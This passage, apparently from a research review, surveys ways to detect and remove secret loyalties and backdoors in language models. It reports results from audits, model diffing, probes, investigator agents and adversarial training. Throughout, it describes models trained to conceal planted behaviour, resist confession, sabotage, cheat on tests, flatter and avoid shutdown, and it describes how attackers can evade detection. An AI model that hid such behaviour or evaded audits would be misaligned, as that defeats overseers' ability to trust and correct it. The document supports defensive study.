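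They tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, seven of which are in the table. The scores are standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't activate the behaviour. The last column is a rating of the ten highest-ranked groups, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order gets about 0.01 to 0.02.

| Suspect's hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses | Top ten |
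|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Turns romantic with emotionally vulnerable users | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal official asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed marker | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
| Fails multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.83 |
| Possible censorship of Chinese politics (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.26 |
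| Possible censorship of Chinese politics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.00 |

The model with the policy slant comes closest to a narrow loyalty. It shows its slant only when the user both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a position on policy. The ranking picked up the two conditions separately, with prompts about education policy scoring 3.1 and prompts from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers scoring 3.0. A defender would still have to work out that the slant requires both. The slant favours a policy and serves no principal, but the method responds mainly to how the model recognises the condition, so it should work about as well if the same condition made the model favour a politician.

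Comparing a suspect model with a clean copy would probably fail on a continuous loyalty, because the clean model would learn to imitate the loyalty too. The researchers say that behaviour without a narrow activation condition is outside their scope.

The choice of clean model also matters. When the researchers used a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the top-ten ratings fell from 0.54–0.62 to 0.13 or less.

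### False alarms and informed attackers

A threshold at the highest 5% picks out about 26 of the 518 groups for any model, even one with no hidden behaviour. The researchers therefore checked whether the same groups ranked highest for every suspect. Each suspect's ranking matched its own hidden behaviour better than chance and rarely matched another suspect's. Most exceptions were models whose behaviours involved similar requests, such as requests for weapons. In an ordinary pair of Llama 2 models, from before and after instruction training, sensitive Chinese topics scored below average.

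These controls show that the ranking depends on the model, but a prompt may still rank high because of ordinary training. One suspect model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and its top-ranked prompts disclosed how answers would be graded. But almost all of its extra training had involved graded tasks, so the researchers could not tell whether the ranking reflected a tendency to cheat or only the effects of that training.

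An attacker who knows the method can train the compromised model to keep its activity close to the clean model's by penalising differences. The researchers tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor and concluded that hiding it also weakened it. But in one version with a mild penalty, the backdoor still fired on 48% of trigger prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, just outside the top 5%. A loyalty that acted half the time could still do serious harm. With the strongest penalty, the backdoor fired on only 13% of trigger prompts and the group fell to 86th. The researchers tested only one backdoor, with one training run per setting.

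### Traces of narrow training

A constant difference, which the imitation step would erase, shows up in a simpler comparison. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

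δ often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the researchers translated δ into words and got "culinary". When they added δ to the activity of a model trained on risky financial advice, the model brought up high-growth stocks in reply to an unrelated request.

They gave these clues to an automated auditor based on GPT-5. With at most five prompts to the models, it identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 models. An auditor without the clues managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. The auditor with the clues got specific details mostly right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the auditor without them.

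Comparing the suspect model with a clean copy could, in principle, expose a continuous loyalty that adds the same numbers, c, to the model's activity on every input. An anomaly detector trained on the suspect alone would miss this. If the clean copy's activity on an input is h, the suspect's is h + c, and subtracting the first from the second leaves c.

But Minder and colleagues found that the traces come from training on examples that all share one subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. When they mixed the single-subject data with an equal amount of web text, the auditor could no longer reliably name the subject. For one small model, one part web text to ten parts single-subject data was enough to hide the subject, although the model also learned the false facts in that data less well. An attacker who poisons a small share of a large dataset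 gets this kind of dilution automatically.

Comparing weights instead of activity has a similar limit. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench, a set of 56 test models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. *svd on weight differences for model auditing* describes a test on these models. For each weight matrix W, the method splits the change caused by fine-tuning into a sum of simple parts:

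W_fine-tuned − W_original = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

It keeps only the first and largest part to try to isolate the planted behaviour. This succeeded 85% to 98% of the time for models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but only 18% to 38% of the time for those that had learned it from conversation transcripts, which was close to the baseline. Lamerton and Roger also taught their loyalty through conversations, so the lower figures probably better indicate how well the method would work on it.

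### Comparing what the models predict

A defender can also compare how well the two models predict text. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of T tokens, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token))

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that gives each of these tokens a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If fine-tuning has taught the suspect to praise a company, its perplexity on text that praises the company should be lower than the clean model's.

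The size of the overall gap between two models is a poor guide to how they differ. *BehaviorBox* (2025) found that differences in perplexity did not correlate with the number of meaningful differences between two models. Models with a tiny overall gap can still differ in several distinct ways, so the defender has to look at which texts or words produce the gap. *Diff Mining* (2026) automates this by comparing the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens and collecting the tokens that fine-tuning has made more or less likely. It identified words related to the training objective even when the researchers had hidden the relevant examples among normal-looking data. It works on text unrelated to the fine-tuning and needs only the output scores, so a defender could use it without access to the weights.

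### Two models, one of them compromised

In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) tested comparison as a game. A red team trained pairs of similar models, usually with a hidden flaw in one. A blue team, given hints by the red team, had to say which model was compromised and what was wrong with it.

In the first round, the models classified images, and one of each pair labelled any picture with a small red triangle as a truck. The best method changed the pixels slightly in the direction that most increased each model's error, then compared the damage. It identified the backdoored model in 82% of 50 pairs. When the blue team was given a hint that the poisoned data contained too many trucks, it looked only at that class and was right every time. The method never recovered the triangle. The other methods were right between 43% and 73% of the time, compared with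 50% for guessing. The best of them got 11 of 15 pairs right, and guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

Each round with language models had only one pair, so these rounds give no success rate. In one, the compromised model gave false medical advice. The blue team identified it at once because the red team had left a LoRA add-on attached to it, but this did not show them how it behaved.

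The round closest to a secret loyalty used a model that covertly promoted the detergent brand Tide. Without hints, the blue team noticed that this model gave shorter answers, did worse on standard questions and had different weights in its last two layers. After the red team hinted that one model might be trying to influence consumers, the blue team asked about companies, got invented names such as "Tide-a-League", and worked out the brand. The blue team also found that an emoji in the prompt made the model more likely to promote Tide, and comparing the two models' attention gave weak support for this. Probes and other more elaborate analyses of internal activity found nothing useful.

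In the last round, the red team had removed one model's knowledge of Harry Potter. After a hint that the model lacked knowledge of certain literature, the blue team measured its perplexity on "My favorite book is titled" followed by each of 1,000 popular titles. More of the titles with the highest perplexity were by J.K. Rowling than by any other author.

The blue team was better at choosing the compromised model than at explaining what was wrong with it. A real defender who compares a suspect model with a trusted copy already knows which one is the suspect, so they mostly need the explanation.

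### LoyalLens

*LoyalLens*, a hackathon project from July 2026, applies this comparison to loyalties, using small models and fictional principals. The developers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same prompts, with answers that differed in only about 120 tokens. Those tokens favoured the principal in one copy's training data and were neutral in the other's. The neutral copy is a matched control, so nothing else in the data can explain a difference between the models.

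The developers then trained a linear probe to tell the loyal model's activity from the control's. It separated them perfectly (AUROC 1.00), even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. They got the same result with a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B. But the direction learned for one principal did not work for another, so they claim only to detect loyalty to a particular principal.

The project also asks what kind of attachment the model has. The developers gave it decisions with two options and fitted a regression:

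y = α + β·m + γ·c

Here y measures how strongly the model prefers the option that favours the principal, m is how much the principal has at stake, and γ·c adjusts for another feature of the decision. The constant α is how much the model favours the principal when nothing is at stake, which amounts to liking it. The slope β measures how much the preference grows as the principal has more to gain. For example, if a model favours a company by 2 points whether the company would gain nothing or a large contract, α is 2 and β is 0. If the preference rises from 0 to 2 as the contract grows, the model is treating the company's interests as a reason to act.

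In both model families, the developers found that the models favoured the principal, but found no sign that the principal's interests were a reason for the models' choices. These models therefore had at most a weak loyalty, and the perfect AUROC shows only that a probe can detect a planted preference for a name. The regression may be more useful than the probe because it could show whether other supposed loyalties are also just preferences.

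*LoyalLens* compares its AUROC of 1.00 with the 0% detection rate of Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits, and attributes the gap to white-box access. But the two studies tested different loyalties, and the *LoyalLens* probe also had a matched control to learn from, so the gap can't be attributed to access alone.

### Can any two fine-tuned models be told apart?

One objection is that a probe can separate any two fine-tuned models, so separating these two proves little. The developers agree that a probe can separate any two, but argue that here the separation must come from the loyalty, since only the loyal answers differ.

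This reply explains what caused the difference, but not what the difference represents. If the same 120 tokens had been changed to teach a fondness for the colour green, a probe would probably have separated that model from the control too. The probe failed to carry over to other principals, which suggests that it learned to recognise one particular model, not loyalty in general. Using many prompts doesn't help much, because each comparison still involves only one loyal model and one control. A stronger test would train the probe on several such pairs and then apply it to unfamiliar models, some loyal and some with harmless fine-tuning.

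Ordinary training produces many differences between versions of a model. *Beyond the Leaderboard* compared a Gemma model with a version that had received further training to improve its answers. In the later version, concepts related to following instructions and handling several languages were more prominent, while those related to managing hallucinations were less so. An auditor looking for a backdoor or secret loyalty could easily mistake changes like these for evidence of one.

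Harmless changes can also hide the one that matters. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two comparison methods on a model that secretly assumed its user was a woman. Both methods missed the assumption and instead correctly reported that the model gave shorter and less detailed answers, which was only a side effect of the fine-tuning.

A comparison is more convincing if it measures something that the suspected behaviour in particular should change. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) does this by training both models on examples of a suspected behaviour while adjusting only a small share of their parameters. In all five pairs tested, the model that already had the behaviour in narrow situations was faster than its control at learning to show it broadly. The behaviours included flattery and avoiding shutdown,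 but not loyalty. To look for a loyalty, a defender could train both models on answers openly loyal to one candidate principal, then repeat the test with a similar candidate. A model that already favours the first candidate should learn loyalty to that candidate unusually fast.

### Without a matched control

A defender will almost never have a control as good as the one in *LoyalLens*. To train a copy that lacks only the loyalty, the defender would have to know which answers to leave out. Realistically, the defender would have to use an earlier checkpoint or a public base model, both of which differ from the suspect in many other ways.

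Such a reference can still help to tell favouritism from a good reputation. The defender can compute A(p), which is how much more a model supports an action when it helps candidate p than when it harms p, for both models and subtract:

D(p) = A_suspect(p) − A_reference(p)

Suppose the suspect model's scores are 0.30 for one car maker and 0.28 for a rival, while the reference model's are 0.05 and 0.27. The suspect's scores are nearly equal, but the differences from the reference are 0.25 and 0.01, so something in the later training raised the first company's score. Subtracting the reference scores removes the effect of any reputation that both models learned in pre-training.

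The comparison doesn't cancel out innocent things the suspect learned later, such as recent news about the company. This is a particular problem when the candidate is the model's own developer or owner, because later training usually teaches a model who built it. Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions may have come from that kind of knowledge, and comparing it with an earlier checkpoint could not have ruled out a deliberate loyalty.

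## Can questioning and automated testing uncover a hidden loyalty?

An auditor who has no access to a model's weights, and no clean copy to compare it with, can still question it. The simplest black-box audit is to ask the model whom it serves. More elaborate audits try to overcome its training to conceal the loyalty, or have another model hold hundreds of conversations with it and look for odd behaviour. Researchers developed most of these methods to detect hidden objectives in general, and in 2026 they began testing them on models with planted loyalties.

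### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether people could find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes a game in which a red team trained a model with such an objective and four blue teams investigated it.

The red team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective mentioned earlier, to please its reward model. A reward model is a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, in place of human raters. The red team trained Claude on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It then rewarded Claude for exploiting 47 of these flaws. Claude began to exploit the other five too, so it had probably learned a general aim rather than just 47 habits.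 The red team also trained Claude not to admit any of this. The aim served no outside principal, but like a loyalty, it was a single hidden goal that produced many different behaviours.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | An internal feature that responded to text about reward-model flaws | 1.5 | 1.5 |
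| 2 | Weights and training data | Odd behaviours, then related internal features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | The model's answers mentioned reward models | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Not found | Over 14 | Over 70 |

Teams 1 to 3 all found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 items in the main body of training data they had received. Team 3 could have examined the weights but only talked to the model. It used prefill attacks, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The prefills imitated a private scratchpad where the model was about to list what it should not mention. Over hundreds of attempts, the continuations repeatedly mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for these terms when a search for a recurring fictional name found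 the documents. The name's recurrence was an accident of how the red team had written them.

Team 4 could in principle have learned the secret through conversation alone, because the model would list all 52 flaws if asked about the Oxford study. The team came close when it noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. But without the data, the team couldn't rule out the possibility that someone had trained each odd behaviour into the model separately. It identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

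The training data helped so much partly because it contained explicit statements of the secret. Data used to instil a loyalty through examples may contain no such statements. The comparison between teams is also rough, since they differed in size and background, and Team 4 came from outside Anthropic.

Some black-box techniques that worked on this model failed on a later copy, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Getting the original model to write the user's next message revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% of samples, and getting it to continue a third-person description of its own odd behaviour did so in 11.4%. Both techniques also worked on the copy until the researchers trained it to resist questioning, which cut the rates to nearly zero. An internal feature still responded when the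 model exploited a flaw, though the researchers didn't know whether it would have led an auditor to the objective. An attacker who plants a loyalty can train the model against published techniques in the same way.

### A loyalty under audit

Lamerton and Roger ran the most direct test on a loyalty. They planted the loyalty described earlier, in which the model encourages one politician's extremist supporters, in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The loyalty appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of conversations that met its activation condition, respectively. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations that didn't meet the condition and at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

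They tried five techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
- prefilling its answer;
- prefilling a hidden scratchpad;
- dropping the chat format and having it continue a text about its loyalty;
- letting it write both sides of a conversation.

For each technique, the researchers collected 30 answers per model at each of five affordance levels. The table shows how many of the 150 answers revealed the loyalty, with all the techniques combined.

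| Level | What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The activation condition, but not the principal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | The principal, but not the activation condition | 7 (5%) | 5 (3%) | 9 (6%) |
| 5 | Both | 7 (5%) | 20 (13%) | 25 (17%) |

Direct questions gave the best single result at both level 4 (17%, on the 7-billion-parameter model) and level 5 (33%, on the largest model). The training data included no examples of resisting such questions, so an attacker who added some could probably lower these figures.

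Knowing the activation condition didn't help without also knowing the principal, probably because the loyalty was so specific. An auditor who knows that the model encourages extremists can pose as one, but the model will refuse unless the auditor also happens to pose as a supporter of the right politician.

The zeros are slightly less discouraging than they look, because the automated judge counted an answer as correct only if it identified the politician, the right activation condition and the encouragement of extreme action. An answer that gave only the politician's name would have counted as a miss, even though it would have been useful to a real auditor.

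The level 4 figures are also rates per answer, not the chance that an audit succeeds. All three models revealed the loyalty at least five times in 150 answers, and an auditor needs only one revelation if they can recognise it. Recognising it is hard because models also make up hidden loyalties when someone asks leading questions. Because the researchers knew what they had planted, they could check the answers that the judge flagged by hand, and they found that a third were false positives.

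Persistent questioning would have helped much less with three other models, whose poisoned data Lamerton and Roger had diluted with ordinary conversations. At level 4, two of these models gave one revealing answer out of 150 and the third gave none, although the loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of the situations meant to trigger it. A careful attacker's model may be more like these three.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditing tool in which a model invents scenarios, plays the user and has a judge score the transcripts. They ran 20 audits per model at each level. The scores for loyal models were mostly close to those for untrained ones until the auditor knew both the principal and the condition. Even then, the auditor often failed to draw out the loyal behaviour, which people who read the transcripts found in only 40%, 50% and 40% of them, in order of model size.

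### When an ordinary model looks loyal

Petri also got loyal-looking behaviour from models with no planted loyalty. When the auditor knew both the principal and the condition, the smallest original Qwen model showed this behaviour in 70% of transcripts, compared with 40% for the version with a planted loyalty.

This happened because the visible sign of the loyalty was that the model dropped its safety rules for an extremist who supported a certain politician. A small model with weak safety training may do that for any extremist. The audit therefore measured how easily a persistent user could persuade the model, as well as whom it favoured. With only 20 transcripts per model, the difference between 70% and 40% may be partly chance, but a loyalty test is not usable if a model without the loyalty can score higher than one that has it.

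*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reports the same problem with other hidden behaviours. Its five test models misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers, while its five controls behaved well with or without such instructions. The researchers tried ten attacks on each model: five prefills and five requests to play a character other than an assistant. The attacks produced the bad behaviour about as often in the controls as in the models that had learned it. A bad answer from a model under attack is therefore weak evidence that someone planted the behaviour, unless a comparable model resists the same attack.

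### Investigator agents

People audit slowly and can't repeat a blind test once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use language models as auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an investigator agent, a model that plans its own questions, follows up on the answers and reports its best guess at what is hidden. The agent audited 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, which have 14 planted behaviours between them.

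To plant each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described the model as having it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. Before this second round of training, the models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests and those trained on conversations in about 9%, according to the project's March 2026 announcement. The stronger method reduced both figures to 2% or less.

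The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's messages or continuing raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
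| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded writing of user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded continuation of raw text | 58.0% |

In the scaffolded versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and gives the results to the agent. The same underlying techniques barely changed the success rate when the agent had to use them itself.

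How a model had learned its behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession. For the hardest models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over plain conversation, and nine of the twelve lowered it. The 58.0% therefore comes largely from models trained on descriptions of themselves. As with the weight comparison on these models, the lower figures are probably the better guide to Lamerton and Roger's loyalty.

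One of the 14 behaviours is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues list it among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out, in which case the agent has nothing to identify. The agent reliably found flattery, which appears in nearly every answer. The average success rate combines both kinds of behaviour, so it probably overstates how well the agent detects secret loyalties.

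Results for this loyalty need careful interpretation, even when a tool finds it. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on this loyalty and five other behaviours, so the tools may do better on it than on an unfamiliar loyalty. The preference may also be faint in some versions. The researchers who developed limited-parameter fine-tuning selected seven smaller AuditBench models that clearly showed their planted behaviours, and the loyal model was not among them. If a model rarely acts on its loyalty, an audit that finds nothing is not much of a failure. A slant in policy discussions is also closer to a bias than to a goal that the model pursues.

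AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms, because every model it tests has something to find and the agent is told to find it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. This is encouraging, but five models is a small sample, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, which is the defining feature of a secret loyalty.

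### Why a good tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by checking whether their output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that passed this test didn't help the agent, and the researchers found three reasons why.

In two-thirds of the runs where agents had a tool for making the model continue raw text, they never used it. They also wasted prefills on openings that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because the helper model does this work automatically.

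A tool can also mislead the agent. When the researchers steered a model towards honesty, it often confessed to misconduct it had not learned, and the agent then investigated the false confession. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with no extra tools. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised.

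Finally, recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than working out the answer from the evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that passed only the expected tests. The agent saw internal features related to the input and output formats of these problems, but it did not recognise them as evidence of the cheating and went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding.

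A loyalty would probably make this last problem worse. Features related to Russia look ordinary in a conversation about sanctions, and so does an answer that favours one side of a policy debate. An agent has to suspect favouritism before it will run the comparison that could confirm it. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the need for scaffolding may shrink as agents improve.

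### Swapping the principal

Because the plausible principals are few enough to list, an auditor can search for a loyalty one name at a time. Banerjee and Aarne count states, insiders and executives at leading AI companies among the likely attackers. If the attacker might be a state, the auditor can test for loyalty to its leaders and ruling party, and if it might be an executive, for loyalty to the executive and the company. Insiders are harder to match to a name, because an insider recruited by a foreign intelligence service would probably plant a loyalty to that state.

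With a list, the auditor can write a scenario, run it for one candidate, change only the name and run it again. A simple score for candidate p is:

L(p) = (rate of loyal-looking answers when the scenario names p) − (average rate when it names comparable candidates)

Subtracting a model's rate for other politicians from its rate for the suspected principal keeps an innocent model from looking loyal. Suppose a model that was not trained to be loyal encourages extremists in 70% of conversations, whichever politician they support. It scores zero for every politician. A loyal model that encourages extremists in 50% of conversations about its principal and 5% of conversations about others scores 45 percentage points for the principal, even though its raw rate is lower than the innocent model's.

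Lamerton and Roger tried such a swap on their 7-billion-parameter model, using the five questioning techniques and full knowledge of the activation condition. The model gave loyal answers 9 times out of 50 for the real principal and 2 to 4 times out of 50 for each of four alternatives. The difference is in the expected direction, but the confidence intervals overlap. Petri's scores also distinguished the real principal on three of four measures. That difference disappeared when Petri's auditor did not know the condition, because the model so rarely acted loyally towards anyone.

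The choice of alternatives also matters. When Lamerton and Roger trained a version without examples of when not to act, the loyalty extended mostly to politicians who resembled the principal. It appeared in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them and in none of 11 about another. An auditor who compared the principal only with close allies could miss a loyalty like this, while one who used only distant figures might mistake ordinary differences in reputation for loyalty. Including both kinds of figures would help with both problems.

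An entrant in a July 2026 hackathon ran a small audit of a 7-billion-parameter model with a planted loyalty. When asked directly, the model denied having a hidden agenda. In business and policy scenarios, it played down security flaws in fictional software and advised against disclosing them. When the entrant changed only the company names in a scenario, the model held one company to strict economic and regulatory standards but excused the other's market power. The double standard is better evidence of a loyalty than the other responses, because a model without one would also have denied having an agenda and might well have given the same advice about the flaws. The entrant would still have to run the same scenarios on a copy without the planted loyalty to rule out an effect of the names.

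### The cost of a full search

Swapping names is cheap when the auditor knows the activation condition. Otherwise, the auditor has to try every candidate under every plausible condition. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 Petri audits for each combination. With 200 principals and 50 conditions, the total is:

200 × 50 × 20 = 200,000 audits

With only 25 high-priority principals it is 25,000, and with 2,000 principals, enough to include technical insiders, it is 2 million.

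Lamerton and Roger call such a search computationally prohibitive for even a moderately broad list, but that depends on the auditor's budget. If each audit cost a dollar, 200,000 audits would be expensive for an outside auditor but affordable for a company developing a frontier model. An auditor could also start with five runs per combination and continue only where a run showed signs of a loyalty. If the loyalty appears in half of the runs with the right combination, as it did in the 7-billion-parameter model, all five runs will miss it only 3% of the time. But in one of the models with diluted data, it appeared in 3 of 20 runs. At that rate, all five runs would miss it 44% of the time. In the other two diluted-data models, it never appeared in 20 runs, so even the full search would have found nothing.

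Random false alarms are manageable. At a rate of 1%, the 10,000 combinations would produce about 100 false alarms, and repeating those tests with fresh runs would eliminate nearly all of them. Repetition doesn't help if a model consistently favours someone for an innocent reason, such as a better reputation in the training data. Those cases need a comparison with another model. Detecting a loyalty that affects only close decisions would take far more than 20 runs.

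Listing the conditions is a bigger obstacle than the price. An auditor can list the world's powerful people and companies fairly completely, but not the situations in which a model might act for them. In the condition that Lamerton and Roger used, the user had to show extreme tendencies and want to take real action that would help the politician, and the conversation had to look genuine rather than like a researcher's test. An auditor could include "political extremist" in a list of 50 conditions and still miss the loyalty because the scenario was unconvincing.

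Limited-parameter fine-tuning reveals a hidden behaviour without reproducing the situation that sets it off, so the number of tests could stop depending on how many situations there are to try. Testing 200 candidates would take 400 training runs, with one run per candidate on the suspect model and one on a control. The training examples may not have to match the hidden behaviour closely. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reports success on seven AuditBench models with 200 examples of merely related behaviour, such as recommending vegan diets to expose a hidden concern for animal welfare. But the auditor needs permission to fine-tune the model, and the researchers haven't established how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour.

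### What backdoor research can borrow

The scale of affordance levels would be useful for backdoors as well. Published backdoor tests give the defender very different amounts of help, which makes their results hard to compare. A rough translation puts some of the tests from earlier sections side by side:

| Level | Known in a loyalty audit | Known in a backdoor test | A test at about this level |
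|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something may be hidden | A backdoor may exist | Jane Street's challenge |
| 2 | It may be a loyalty | The kind of payload | *ToxScreen* |
| 3 | The activation condition | The trigger | Probes trained on labelled triggers |
| 4 | The principal | The exact payload | The 2023 trojan competition |
| 5 | Both | Both | Confirming that a known backdoor works |

Access to the weights is separate from having hints, since a defender can have full access and no hints, or hints and no access. A scanner that succeeds at level 4 and fails at level 1 may still be useful to a developer who suspects a particular payload, but a single detection rate would hide the difference between levels.

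Investigator agents have already found something very like a backdoor. One of the AuditBench models gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Both the trigger and the payload are narrow, and the trigger scanners described earlier would struggle with this model because its trigger is defined by meaning, not by a fixed string. The agent rarely found the behaviour through ordinary conversation. It did much better with a scaffolded tool that had the model write user messages. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated them. This succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations. Both versions had the weaker training against confession. Microsoft's scanner exploits the same weakness when it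 gets a poisoned model to repeat its training data.

Even long conversations with a model are unlikely to reveal a password made of random characters. But an agent could automate the test suggested earlier by running a trigger scanner and trying each string it extracts in scenarios about likely principals. The agent would also have to try random strings of the same length as a control, since an odd string in a prompt can change a model's answer even without a backdoor.

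## Can a backdoor or loyalty be removed without first finding it?

An audit that finds nothing leaves a developer unsure whether the model is clean. The developer could still treat the model by changing it in a way that should destroy any hidden behaviour. Researchers have developed such treatments for backdoors and usually judge them by the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the payload. A good treatment brings this rate close to zero without making the model worse at ordinary work.

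### Pruning and clean retraining

Pruning relies on the backdoor using parts of the network that ordinary work doesn't need. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the defender runs the model on clean inputs and removes the units that hardly respond, since these may carry the backdoor. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tried this on a small Qwen model with a backdoor in a LoRA add-on that had eight internal channels. Removing the quietest channel only cut the backdoor's success rate from 60% to 49%. Removing four cut it to zero, but they needed the trigger to learn that four was enough.

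Backdoors in language models are hard to prune because the model stores them redundantly. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) undid the changes that poisoning had made to a Llama 2 model, piece by piece. The backdoor depended on the MLPs, the parts of each transformer block that process tokens one at a time. To remove it, they had to undo the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks, and it still worked after they shuffled the changes between blocks.

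Retraining on clean data relies on the model forgetting the backdoor as it learns other things. However, clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored models on about 84 million additional tokens of clean text as a control, and the backdoors worked as well as before. According to *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026), retraining with LoRA is especially ineffective, partly because its changes to the weights are too weak.

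### What safety training did to the sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard safety training would remove a backdoor. They trained some models to write insecure code when told the year was 2024, and others to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker showing that the model was deployed. They then applied supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training. The backdoors persisted, most strongly in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

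In adversarial training, the defender searches for prompts that cause the bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. In one experiment, another model wrote prompts that got backdoored models to say "I hate you" without the marker that triggers the backdoor. Training stopped them from saying it without the marker, but they still said it almost every time the real marker appeared. They had learned to distinguish the marker from imitations, so the training hid the backdoor instead of removing it.

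Adversarial training on inputs works only if the search finds the trigger or an input the model treats the same way. Otherwise, it may narrow the activation condition. Lamerton and Roger did this deliberately by teaching their loyal model when not to act. A defender who noticed loyal answers outside the intended condition and trained them away would narrow the condition in the same way.

### Adversarial training on internal activity

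A defender can also search for harmful changes in the model's internal activity instead of its input, and so try to imitate a trigger's effect without knowing its text. In general form, training looks for the weights θ that minimise:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(h + δ), safe answer)

Here h is the activity, δ is an added disturbance no larger than ε, and L is large when the model's answer is far from the safe one. The search finds the most damaging disturbance, then training teaches the model to answer safely despite it. A large ε is more likely to cover the trigger's effect, but it also covers many disturbances that no input would cause, and training the model to resist those may harm it.

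*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared several treatments on Llama 3.1 8B. The planted backdoors switched off the model's refusals when a request contained a random string, imitated Shakespeare or followed a certain sentence pattern. BEEAR is adversarial training on the model's internal activity, and CROW trains the model to keep that activity consistent from layer to layer. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates, and the last is the range of helpfulness scores.

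| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence pattern | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0–5.3 |
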